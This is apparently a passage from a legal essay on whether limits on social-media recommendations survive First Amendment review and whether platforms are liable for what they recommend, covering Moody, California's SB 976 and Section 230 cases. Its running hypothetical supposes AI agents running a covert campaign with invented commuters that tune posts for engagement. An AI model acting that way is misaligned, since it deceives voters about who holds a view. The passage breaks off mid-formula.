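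Keller is less optimistic about consumer protection law. The government can keep unhealthy food off the market, but it has far less power to restrict unhealthy reading. She thinks requiring platforms to explain their algorithms would be useful but would do little by itself to reduce the spread of harmful posts.

### Whose speech does a limit restrict?

A limit on recommendations affects at least three groups, and the argument for it looks different depending on whose right is at stake.

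The author's claim is the most familiar. The law in *Playboy* regulated cable companies, but a company that supplied the programs successfully challenged it under its own First Amendment rights. An author could likewise challenge a law that regulated only platforms. Under Miller's theory, this claim weakens as the audience grows, but under *Buckley* it does not.

A platform can claim that its ranking is expression, a question the Supreme Court took up in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Keller compares the platform to the editor of an anthology, who has rights in the selection separate from those of the writers. The message a ranking expresses may be as mundane as "I predict that you'll like this". She finds the claim unconvincing when a platform uses it to contest liability for illegal posts, but stronger against rules that are neutral between users. For example, a law requiring chronological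 feeds treats every author alike but replaces the platform's preferred order with the state's.

Miller gives platforms less protection because a company's freedom to edit does little for anyone's self-respect or independence of thought. Miller would protect that freedom only as far as it serves the public, which would leave room for rules that stop a few companies from narrowing the range of views people see.

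Listeners have interests on both sides. Reed's opinion in *Kovacs* distinguished people who want to hear a speaker from those who want to be left alone. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. It upheld a rule that made radio and television stations cover opposing views, because there were too few frequencies for everyone to have one. But the Court has rarely applied that reasoning outside broadcasting, and a social media platform can carry any number of posts.

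Listeners' interests are the best argument for a privacy setting but a poor one for a fixed cap. Someone who turns off political recommendations gets what they asked for. Under a cap of 5,000 viewers, the next person who would have liked to see a post can't, and nobody asked whether they wanted the limit. A cap on shares also restricts the speech of the people sharing, such as a commuter who passes on a post about a toll with the words "this is exactly right."

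### Two caps under the *Ward* test

Suppose a state prohibits platforms from allowing more than 10,000 shares of any post in one day. Platforms could apply the limit without reading any posts, so the law would probably count as content-neutral if the state gave a suitable reason for it. Protecting voters from misleading arguments about the toll would not be a suitable reason. Slowing all fast-spreading posts to give moderators time to review them might be, though a court could ask what the moderators would be looking for.

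Narrow tailoring is the harder requirement for a flat cap on shares. If 1,000 posts reached the cap in a month and covert campaigns wrote 20 of them, the other 980 would be jokes, sports clips, news and sincere opinions that have nothing to do with the problem. In *Ward*, every concert that was too loud disturbed the neighbors. The Court contrasted New York's rule with a ban on handing out leaflets, which would suppress a great deal of speech that caused no litter or fraud. A flat cap looks more like the leaflet ban.

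The state could respond that speed itself is the problem and that all 1,000 posts contribute to it. It would then need evidence that fast sharing does harm regardless of what people share. It would also have to explain why the law helps if an operator can avoid the limit by spreading a message across 5,000 posts. *Ward* doesn't require a perfect solution, but the state must show that it would achieve its goal less effectively without the rule.

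The law would probably leave enough other channels open. The author could still post, write to followers and talk to reporters, and people who could not share the post could write their own. A pause of a few hours would be easier to defend than a permanent ceiling because it would only delay the post from reaching more people. There is a reasonable chance that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to a flat cap, but it is unclear whether the cap would survive.

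If the state applied the same limit only to "harmful" posts, someone would have to read a post to know whether the limit applied, and the harm would come from what the post says. The law would fail *Ward*'s neutrality requirement, and under *Playboy* it would face strict scrutiny even though every post stayed online. The state would then have to show that no less restrictive measure, such as a filter users could turn on, would work.

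The word "harmful" would also cause trouble. In *Kovacs*, Reed accepted "loud and raucous" because people know from daily use what it means. He contrasted it with a New York law against magazines filled with stories of "bloodshed or lust". The Court had struck down that law a year earlier because an honest seller of war stories could not tell whether it applied. A platform would have similar difficulty deciding whether a one-sided post about a bridge toll is harmful.

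## Are algorithmic recommendations protected speech?

A cap on shares or recommendations also restricts the platform, which can challenge the cap under the First Amendment if its ranking counts as its own speech. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny if the cap was content-neutral and strict scrutiny if it was not. If ranking is not speech, the platform has no First Amendment claim of its own, and courts would normally ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason for the law.

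In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a company's content rules as speech, but it did not decide whether feeds that only respond to users' behavior are also speech. Much of the dispute since then has been about a California law on children's feeds.

### What *Moody* decided

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms filter, rank and label posts. The Texas law barred platforms from "censoring" users because of their views, whether by removing their posts or demoting them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold, but another sided with Texas and held that content moderation is not speech.

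In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law in general instead of as it applies to one company, so it had to show that a substantial share of the laws' applications were unconstitutional. The lower courts had looked mainly at the largest platforms' main feeds and had not considered how the laws affected other features, such as direct messages.

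Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds. In earlier cases the Court had protected a newspaper's choice of articles, a cable company's choice of channels and a parade organizer's choice of marchers. People who compile others' speech into an expressive product of their own are speaking, even if they exclude only a few items. Kagan put Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage in this category because the companies write standards describing what they disfavor and build algorithms to remove or demote it.

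But she acknowledged that these feeds rank posts mostly by each user's interests and past activity. In a footnote, she wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore independent standards for content.

In a separate opinion, reproduced in part by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett said the First Amendment protects company managers' decision to remove posts promoting a certain candidate, even if the algorithm they build to find those posts does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked, in a passage quoted by The Nation (2024), whether any person has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what is hateful. Barrett didn't answer, but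 said the inquiry would be "fact intensive" and would vary by function and platform, according to AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett*.

Barrett's doubts matter because she was one of only five justices, including Kagan, who wrote it, to fully support the majority opinion. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* explains that three other justices regarded the majority's analysis of the feeds as dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind lower courts.

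Readers of *Moody* disagree about how much it protects. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) agrees with the Court that platforms have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but treats Barrett's examples as possible exceptions. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports regulating feeds, interprets the ruling as protecting companies only when they enforce their own content guidelines. Under that interpretation, much of what an engagement-driven feed does would be unprotected.

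### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, became law in September 2024. It prohibits online services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The term is broader than it sounds and includes, with some exceptions, any part of a service that recommends, selects or prioritizes users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device.

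A platform therefore can't use a 15-year-old's viewing history to choose the next video, even if the video is about algebra. It can still answer searches, deliver direct messages and show posts from a creator the user has asked for. The default limit on personalized feeds is an hour a day, and parents can change it or choose a feed that doesn't use their child's data. At first the law applies only to users the platform knows are minors. From January 1, 2027, platforms must follow state rules for working out users' ages.

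SB 976 is a kind of reach rule because it removes one of the ways posts spread, regardless of their content. If the toll campaign made a video for teenagers, a platform couldn't use a 16-year-old's history of watching videos about buses to recommend it to her. She could still find it by searching.

NetChoice challenged the law in November 2024. Judge Edward Davila of the federal trial court in San Jose left most of it in place, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit largely agreed in September 2025. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for all three judges that an algorithm promoting a platform's own message was "likely to be protected speech", while one that selects content based on users' online activity "probably is not expressive", according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds California Restrictions On Social Media Recommendations*. Courts would have to examine each company's feed to tell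 which kind it was, so NetChoice could not bring that claim for its members. Its facial challenge also failed because it had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the panel also ruled on two default settings that resemble possible reach rules. One hides like and share counts from minors. The panel considered it content-based and probably unconstitutional, because California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. The other makes minors' accounts private, so only people connected to them can see their posts. That setting limits reach directly, but the panel found that it was not content-based and survived intermediate scrutiny.

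A state defending a limit on who sees a post can therefore cite an appeals court decision, though the case concerned a default setting for children that parents can change. Hiding share counts, so that a swarm's posts look less popular, is a milder restriction than capping shares, but it could face a stricter test because of the decision's ruling on likes.

NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the decision took effect that November. Google and Meta filed their own lawsuits the same day, and TikTok brought another.

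### Why Davila refused to block it

The companies now had to show how their own feeds worked. Meta (2025) told the court that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Sue To Block California Law Restricting Recommendations* reports that Meta compared the law to making a museum or bookstore abandon its categories and arrange everything at random.

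On August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the feed restrictions. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026), he used the companies' engineering declarations to divide their systems into two stages. First, a platform removes material that breaks its rules. Davila considered this expressive because people write the rules based on judgments about which content is objectionable. Then prediction models estimate how a user will respond to each remaining post, and the software combines the estimates into a score. Meta's models, for example, predict the probability that someone will like a post, comment on it or finish a video.

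Davila found no message in the scoring. TikTok said that recommending a video conveyed to users that it matched the company's values and would probably inform or entertain them. YouTube and Meta described similar messages. Davila answered that the companies don't decide what is interesting, because they rely on a model to predict what will keep each user engaged. Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, quotes his comparison of the algorithms to "a mirror". Keller had been willing to count "I predict that you'll like this" as a message, however mundane, but Davila was not.

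The companies replied that engineers make expressive choices when they design the software. A simple scoring formula shows why this argument is stronger than Davila's mirror suggests:

Score = chance of a like + *w* × chance of a comment

Engineers choose *w*, the weight given to comments. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking an angry post about the toll and a 4% chance of commenting on it. For the transport department's explanation, the chances are 10% and 1%. If *w* is 1, the angry post scores 0.09 and the explanation 0.11, so the explanation ranks first. If *w* is 5, the angry post ranks first, with 0.25 to the explanation's 0.15. The user's interests are the same in both cases, but the platform's choice of *w* changes which post the user sees first.

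Davila held that choosing to maximize engagement is not by itself an expressive message. That is plausible if engineers chose 5 because it kept people on the app longest, but less so if they chose it because the company wanted users to argue about public issues. The same formula could then be speech for one company and not for another, depending on why the engineers chose the number.

Davila also rejected the companies' argument that the law violates users' right to receive information. In *Playboy*, cable operators had blocked programs for two-thirds of the day, while SB 976 leaves every post available to minors who look for it. His ruling is preliminary, and he said further evidence could change the outcome. Later in August he refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google,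 Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### The case against the distinction

Davis reports in *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* that Google, Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit in September 2026 to block the law. A group of law professors, including the dean of UC Berkeley's law school, supported the companies. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) quotes the professors' argument that constitutional protection covers "how to say it" as well as what to say, and so extends to deciding which messages belong together in a compilation. The professors see no constitutional difference between moderating posts and personalizing a feed.

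Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects to Davila's emphasis on moral judgment. Davila wrote that moderation decisions carry a "moral valence" and personalization does not. Calvert asks why the Constitution should protect a decision that content is bad but not a decision that it will interest someone. Editors often choose stories because they expect them to sell, and a newspaper that put celebrity gossip on its front page for that reason would still be speaking. The best reply is that the newspaper's editor has at least chosen the story, while a platform's engineers have chosen a formula and may never see the posts it promotes.

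Supporters of California's law say that ranking software evaluates people, not messages. EPIC (2026) and a group of law and technology scholars made this argument in a brief that Davila quoted. But a system can't predict whether someone will comment on a post without information about the post. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, describes how Facebook runs thousands of signals about users and posts through hundreds of prediction models, then combines the results with another model. Engineers add manual rules that filter out posts likely to offend and keep a mix of content types. Such a feed does more than reflect users' behavior, though it may still not amount to editing.

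Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), complains that courts treat Kagan's footnote and Barrett's unanswered question as if they had settled the matter. He is right that neither did. Kagan's footnote refers to feeds that respond "solely" to behavior, but Facebook and YouTube also apply content standards. *Moody* didn't decide that every part of such a feed is speech, either. The Texas law interfered with the platforms' content standards, whereas SB 976 leaves platforms free to remove what they like. At this stage the companies had to show that they were likely to win, so the lack of a settled answer weakened their case.

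Civil-liberties groups focus on users instead. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, summarizes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argue that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts from other users. This argument could succeed even if the court decides that the platforms' ranking isn't expressive. Davila answers that teenagers can search, but a large part of what recommendations do is show people things they wouldn't know to search for, such as a songwriter or a toll proposal they have never heard of.

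California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions, as Davis, in *California To Court*, reports. The appeal appears to be still pending.

### Three feeds

The distinction between expressive and behavioral ranking is easiest to apply to feeds simpler than those in the court cases. Suppose a local platform carries the toll campaign's posts and considers three ways of ranking them.

A platform's editor might write a policy that ranks original reporting first and anonymous accounts last, and have software apply it. The campaign's invented commuters would rank low if they posted anonymously, and so would a real whistleblower who did the same. Under *Moody*, this ranking is almost certainly speech, and Barrett's example suggests that it stays protected even if nobody at the company reads the posts. The platform could therefore challenge a law requiring chronological order.

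The platform ranks posts only by **predicted clicks**, the chance that each user will open them. Davila would not treat this ranking as speech, Nelson thought it probably wasn't, and the Supreme Court has not decided. The campaign's agents would do well under this ranking because they keep rewriting their posts to match whatever gets a response. The feed could promote the case against the toll even if the platform's owner supported it, so it is hard to say what view the owner would be expressing.

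**A language model told to promote "quality".** The platform gives an AI model a one-line instruction to put high-quality posts first. By Davila's reasoning, the feed looks expressive because "quality" is a value judgment about posts, not a prediction about users. But he also said that editorial judgment consists in choosing what to convey, and the company has left that choice to the model. If the model ranks the toll posts low, the company may not know whether that is because they are repetitive or because the model is biased toward tolls.

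Peters would probably give this third feed less protection. Writing before *Moody*, Peters argued that a company gives up its editorial autonomy when it uses AI whose decisions the programmers don't determine in advance. The platform could weaken that objection with a modest amount of human work, such as writing two pages on what it means by quality, checking the model's ranking of 500 posts and correcting the mistakes. The model would then be carrying out a policy much like the editor's. A court would have to decide how much of this work is enough, and *Moody* gives little guidance.

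Combining the methods makes things harder still. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* raises the case of an algorithm that both personalizes a feed and enforces content rules, and considers the answer unclear. Davila could separate the two functions because the companies removed prohibited posts before they scored the rest. But a platform could put a judgment about content into the score itself:

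Score = chance of a click + 0.1 × quality rating

Suppose one of the campaign's posts has a 30% chance of a click and a quality rating of 0.2, while a news report has a 25% chance and a rating of 0.9. Ranking by clicks alone would put the campaign's post first. If the platform adds a tenth of the quality rating to the click probability, the report ranks first, with a score of 0.34 to the post's 0.32. A law against ranking by predicted clicks would then also disrupt an order that depends on the platform's opinion of the posts.

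Platforms could easily adopt such a formula if it brought them constitutional protection. A court might check how often the quality rating changed the feed's order, and dismiss the platform's claim if it rarely did. This test would require detailed evidence about each feed, and the result could change with the next software update.

### Limiting engagement ranking for adults

A state might try to make feeds less useful to the toll campaign by prohibiting platforms from using predictions about adults' behavior to recommend posts by accounts those adults don't follow. If Davila's reasoning holds, the platforms couldn't demand strict or even intermediate scrutiny based on their own speech. The state also wouldn't have to identify AI-written posts or decide whether any were misleading.

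Authors and readers could still sue. An author who lost an audience because of the law could cite *Playboy* and *Buckley*, and readers could make the same argument as the civil-liberties groups in California. The state could answer, as Davila did, that every post remained available through searches and follows. That answer would be less convincing for a hard cap on shares or views, which could stop a post from reaching people who wanted it. It would not work for a content-based law, such as one that restricted only political recommendations.

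The state's reason for the law would also be different. California says it wants to protect children's mental health from feeds that keep them scrolling, and a child can lose sleep over cooking videos as easily as over political ones. Parents can also waive the restrictions. A law meant to make adults less easily persuaded would depend on how messages affect people's opinions, and it would have no parental waiver.

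*Moody* makes that purpose risky. Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of views on large platforms, and the Supreme Court held that this interest could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny. A state that said AI swarms had made opposition to the toll look too popular would be making nearly the same argument. If engagement ranking is not speech, the platforms couldn't rely on this part of *Moody* directly, but authors could argue that the state had restricted their audience because their posts were persuasive. A safer aim would be to give people control over their personal data or to stop operators from deceiving them with fake accounts, though the legislature would need evidence that limiting engagement ranking served that aim.

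Davila's reasoning might also apply to advertising. PPC Land points out that ad systems rank ads with similar probability models, so a state could argue that choosing which ad to show a user isn't speech either. The campaign would still have its own right to pay for an ad, which is strong under *Buckley*.

A law limited to engagement ranking could make it harder for outsiders to exploit a feed, but it would still leave the owner free to slant it. An owner who told engineers to promote posts against the toll would be using the feed to express a view, and would have the strongest First Amendment claim. Claiming a feed as speech can, however, expose a platform to lawsuits. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* explains that in *Anderson v. TikTok*, another federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat recommendations as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

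## Can a platform be sued for what it recommends?

Before *Anderson*, federal appeals courts treated recommending posts as part of publishing them, and most still do. People have sued platforms over terrorist attacks, a genocide, two racist mass shootings and the death of a child, each time claiming that a recommender system helped cause the harm. Most have lost, but judges increasingly disagree about why. The reason matters for the toll campaign because Congress could allow such suits by amending Section 230 if that statute were the only obstacle, but amending it would do much less if the main problem is proving that a recommendation injured someone.

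### The terrorism cases

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives sued Facebook, claiming it had helped the group, partly by recommending its content to people who might like it. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, in New York, held that Section 230 barred the suit. The majority reasoned that a company is still a publisher when it uses software to match posts with people's interests. It also found that arranging other people's posts did not make Facebook their co-creator, even if users had not looked for them. A New York state court later adopted this reasoning in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025).

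Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. Facebook's software also suggested friends, groups and events, and he argued that a company that does this is doing more than publishing because it is "proactively creating networks of people". Judges who want to narrow Section 230 still cite him.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). ISIS had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family sued Google, saying YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Court heard the case alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The *Taamneh* plaintiffs relied on a statute that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an act of international terrorism.

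The justices ruled unanimously for the companies in *Taamneh*. The platforms' software matched ISIS videos with likely viewers the same way it matched any other content, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies knowingly helped with the nightclub attack. The claims in *Gonzalez* seemed to fail for the same reason, so the Court sent that case back without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

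*Taamneh* shows that a plaintiff may gain little from getting past Section 230. The statute only provides a defense, so the plaintiff still needs some other law that makes the recommendation wrongful, and must connect the recommendation to an injury.

### The appeals courts divide

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok's For You page showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a dare called the Blackout Challenge. The girl tried it and died. TikTok argued that Section 230 protected it because other users had made the videos.

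The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, disagreed. Relying on *Moody*, it concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own (first-party) speech. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so it did not apply. The court let the mother's suit continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist had murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The child of one victim sued Facebook, claiming that its algorithms had fed racist propaganda to the killer to keep him engaged. The court compared Facebook's ranking to a newspaper editor's choice of which articles go on the front page. Editors make such choices as part of publishing, so Section 230 barred the claim.

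The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached a similar result in April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. Two Rohingya women, members of a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, blamed Facebook for violence that drove them from their villages. They sought at least $150 billion for themselves and other victims. They argued that Facebook promoted posts that got strong reactions, that hateful posts got the most, and that people who saw the likes and comments on their hateful posts wrote more of them.

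According to *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, matching users with posts is publishing even when the users didn't ask to see them. The plaintiffs had not shown that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts, so Meta had not contributed to what made those posts unlawful. The court applied Section 230 and did not address what had caused the violence.

But two of the three judges thought their court's precedents were wrong. Judge Marsha Berzon would limit "publisher" to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post. She thinks recommending is closer to direct marketing or matchmaking. Judge Ryan Nelson agreed that courts had interpreted the word too broadly. But he doubted that Facebook is a "product" under product liability law, so he expected the plaintiffs to lose even without Section 230.

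In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the judges for raising these doubts at all and describes the facts as a straightforward Section 230 situation. The plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

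The Ninth Circuit was still following its old rule in November. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a woman said that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between sex traffickers and vulnerable people. The panel held that Section 230 barred this claim and that *Moody* had not changed the rule. It let her pursue another claim, that Instagram lacked an adequate tool for reporting trafficking, because the company could add one without necessarily having to monitor posts. The decision is not binding precedent.

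### The Buffalo shooting

The fullest argument about liability for recommendations took place in New York. On May 14, 2022, a white teenager drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighborhood of Buffalo and killed ten people and wounded three. He believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. Survivors and relatives filed four suits against Meta, Alphabet, Reddit, Amazon and other companies whose services he had used.

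The plaintiffs conceded that the racist posts were constitutionally protected and that Section 230 shielded the companies from liability for merely publishing them. They argued that the platforms were defective products because their recommendation software had steered the shooter toward violent and racist content. They said addictive features had also kept him online, where he became isolated and radicalized.

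A trial judge let the suits proceed, but an intermediate appeals court dismissed them 3–2 in July 2025. Justice Lindley wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs could not plausibly claim the teenager would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Their case depended on what other users had posted, so Section 230 barred it. Lindley would also have dismissed a case based on addiction alone, because the shooter's crime broke the chain of causation.

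Lindley also thought the reasoning in *Anderson* would make platforms liable for too much. If recommending a post makes it the platform's own content, a platform with a ranked feed could be liable for every defamatory post its users write. Congress passed Section 230 largely to prevent such liability, after a New York court treated an online service as a publisher because it had removed some offensive posts.

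Justice Nowak, in dissent, focused on features that had little to do with what users posted. The complaints described notifications that arrived through the night, weak parental controls, and obstacles to closing an account. The companies could have fixed these without reading any posts. Nowak compared these features to a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit had let a suit over that filter proceed in 2021.

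Each opinion describes only part of the plaintiffs' theory. Night-time notifications can harm a teenager whatever he is reading, but they don't explain why this teenager planned a racist massacre. Once the plaintiffs cite racist posts to explain that, their claim starts to look like one against the platform for publishing those posts.

The case then went to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Outside groups had proposed different limits on Section 230. The Center for Democracy & Technology had told the lower court that recommendation algorithms are simply tools for publishing on a large scale. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argued that Section 230 should protect recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to the harmful content beyond amplifying it. That test would protect a platform that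 spread the toll posts, but perhaps not one that helped write them.

On November 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 for the companies. The majority dismissed the claims against Amazon, its subsidiary Twitch, Discord and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs had not said in their complaints what made those services addictive. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit because the shooter's actions were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how those companies had designed their platforms, according to *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026). A lawyer for one victim's family said they were considering their options.

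The majority opinion is unsigned and six paragraphs long. Goldman speculates in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026) that Judge Jenny Rivera's long dissent was originally meant to be the majority opinion, until Judge Caitlin Halligan changed sides. A footnote limits the decision to the case's unusual facts, in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the shooter, who then harmed the plaintiffs.

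Halligan cast the fourth vote but agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She joined the majority because of causation. The shooter had planned his attack in detail, and she knew of no court that had held that provocative content caused someone to commit a violent crime. If a correlation between using social media and committing a harmful act were enough, she wrote, potential liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least."

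She also questioned how far Section 230 reaches. New York courts ask whether a company was performing a traditional editorial function, but Goldman quotes her as saying that this test does little to settle whether what modern platforms do qualifies. The three dissenters would have let the suits against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit proceed. So although the companies won, four of the seven judges were unwilling to treat Section 230 as a complete defense to claims about algorithms.

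### Trials before appeals

Platforms value Section 230 partly because it can end a suit before the expensive stages begin. A federal ruling in August 2026 made that protection less secure. The ruling came in thousands of suits by individuals, school districts and states that accuse Meta and other companies of designing platforms that addict young users. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others continue, and Meta appealed at once.

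A company that loses a ruling of this kind must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Courts make an exception for a right not to face trial, such as the immunity that some government officials have, because a trial would destroy that right. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 gives companies a defense to liability but not a right to avoid trial.

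Meta pointed to a clause in the statute under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen read this to mean that Section 230 overrides those laws, and thought Congress had included any overlap with the words about liability as a deliberate precaution. She noted that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare someone a trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

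The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that early dismissal would now be harder for both large and small services (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). That is true when a trial judge wrongly rejects the defense. But judges can still dismiss a suit at the start, and a company can ask permission to appeal early, as Meta did without success earlier in the litigation. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a longer trend in which courts have weakened the law while Congress talks about reforming or repealing it.

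The cost of defending lawsuits could affect what people see even if platforms win. Suppose a local platform carrying the toll posts earns $200,000 a year from recommending political posts, and defending a lawsuit through trial would cost it $3 million. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of such a suit each year, the expected cost is $300,000 a year, and it would save money by no longer recommending political posts. The bridge inspector's warning would then disappear from recommendations along with the swarm's posts.

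Similar claims have already reached juries in state courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law. The Los Angeles plaintiff had used the platforms herself and said their features had harmed her directly, which is the kind of suit the Buffalo ruling's footnote leaves open. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit's decision allowed 2,400 addiction suits to proceed.

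MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that Meta also asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review a Nevada ruling. The ruling let the state's attorney general pursue claims that Meta had designed its services to addict young users. Meta argues that both the First Amendment and Section 230 bar such claims. A decision on Section 230 could settle part of what the Court left open in *Gonzalez*, though a case about addictive features might reveal little about liability for a feed that spreads political posts.

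### Can a feed be both?

Platforms describe their feeds as their own speech when they challenge a law and as other people's speech when someone sues them over a post. Companies sometimes take both positions in one complaint. In November 2026, Meta, TikTok and Google challenged a new California ban on personalized feeds for children under 16, a separate law from SB 976. They relied on both the First Amendment and Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

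These positions are less contradictory than they sound. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses itself by choosing the letter, but the words are still the reader's. If the letter is libelous, the newspaper may have to pay damages for publishing it, a liability that Section 230 spares online services. A law that protects publishers from liability for other people's words assumes that they will make choices about those words. Judges in both cases compared feeds to newspapers, in *Moody* to show that ranking is speech and in *M.P.* to show that it is publishing.

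On this view, the Third Circuit was wrong in *Anderson* to treat TikTok's choice of a video as if TikTok had provided the video. The choice may have conveyed a message, such as "you'll like this", but the dare was in the video. Berzon replies that a recommendation is a separate message that no user wrote, so the platform should be responsible for it. She has a point, but the plaintiff must then show that the recommendation itself, and not just the video, caused harm.

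Lindley's cat videos suggest checking whether the plaintiff would still have been injured if the feed had recommended harmless videos. A child who stays up all night because videos play automatically loses sleep whatever they show, so that claim doesn't depend on anyone's posts. The claims in *Force*, *M.P.* and *Doe 1* clearly do. *Anderson* is harder, because showing the dare to a ten-year-old is worse than showing the same video to a doctor who studies such accidents. Part of the harm comes from matching the video to the viewer, which only the platform did.

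The table shows which defenses a platform could base on its ranking.

| | Harm depends on users' posts | Harm does not depend on users' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking is the platform's speech | First Amendment, plus Section 230 in most federal appeals courts but not the Third Circuit | First Amendment only |
| Ranking is not the platform's speech | Section 230 only | Neither |

Lindley wrote that the last combination, in which neither defense applies, could never occur. The majority described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" because Section 230 protects a platform if its recommendations are other people's content, and the First Amendment protects it if they are its own speech. But a platform that ranks posts only by predicted clicks could have neither defense in a suit over notifications and automatic play.

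Even if a platform's ranking counts as speech, some suits against it can still succeed, since speakers pay damages for defamation and fraud. Nowak warned that if the First Amendment blocked every claim involving expression, patients could not sue doctors for failing to explain the risks of an operation.

Courts also disagree about which row of the table a feed belongs in when it maximizes engagement. The Buffalo plaintiffs said that the platforms chose posts to maximize the shooter's engagement. Lindley took this to mean that the algorithms did more than respond to the shooter's behavior, and so counted as protected speech under *Moody*. A year later, Judge Davila treated maximizing engagement as a reason to deny protection in the SB 976 case.

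In his 2025 opinion on SB 976, Nelson suggested that ranking posts by users' behavior is probably not expressive, which weakens a platform's First Amendment claim. In *Doe 1* he wrote that personalized recommendations can be a platform's own message, which weakens its Section 230 defense. He acknowledged that the two legal questions are distinct and that courts have not worked out how they fit together. If judges applied both views to the same feed, the platform could lose both defenses. That would be hard to justify, because the feed would count as the company's own content when someone sued the company but as nobody's expression when the state regulated it.

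### Who could sue over the toll campaign?

Each of these plaintiffs could point to a death, an injury or an addiction. The toll campaign changes people's minds, and courts don't compensate people for being persuaded by a post, so a voter who regrets opposing the toll has no obvious claim against anyone.

Causation would be a problem even if it were an injury. In civil cases, plaintiffs generally have to show that something more likely than not caused their harm. For a group of people who saw a message, the chance that it caused a particular person's opinion is roughly:

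Chance of causation = (rate with the message − rate without it) / rate with the message

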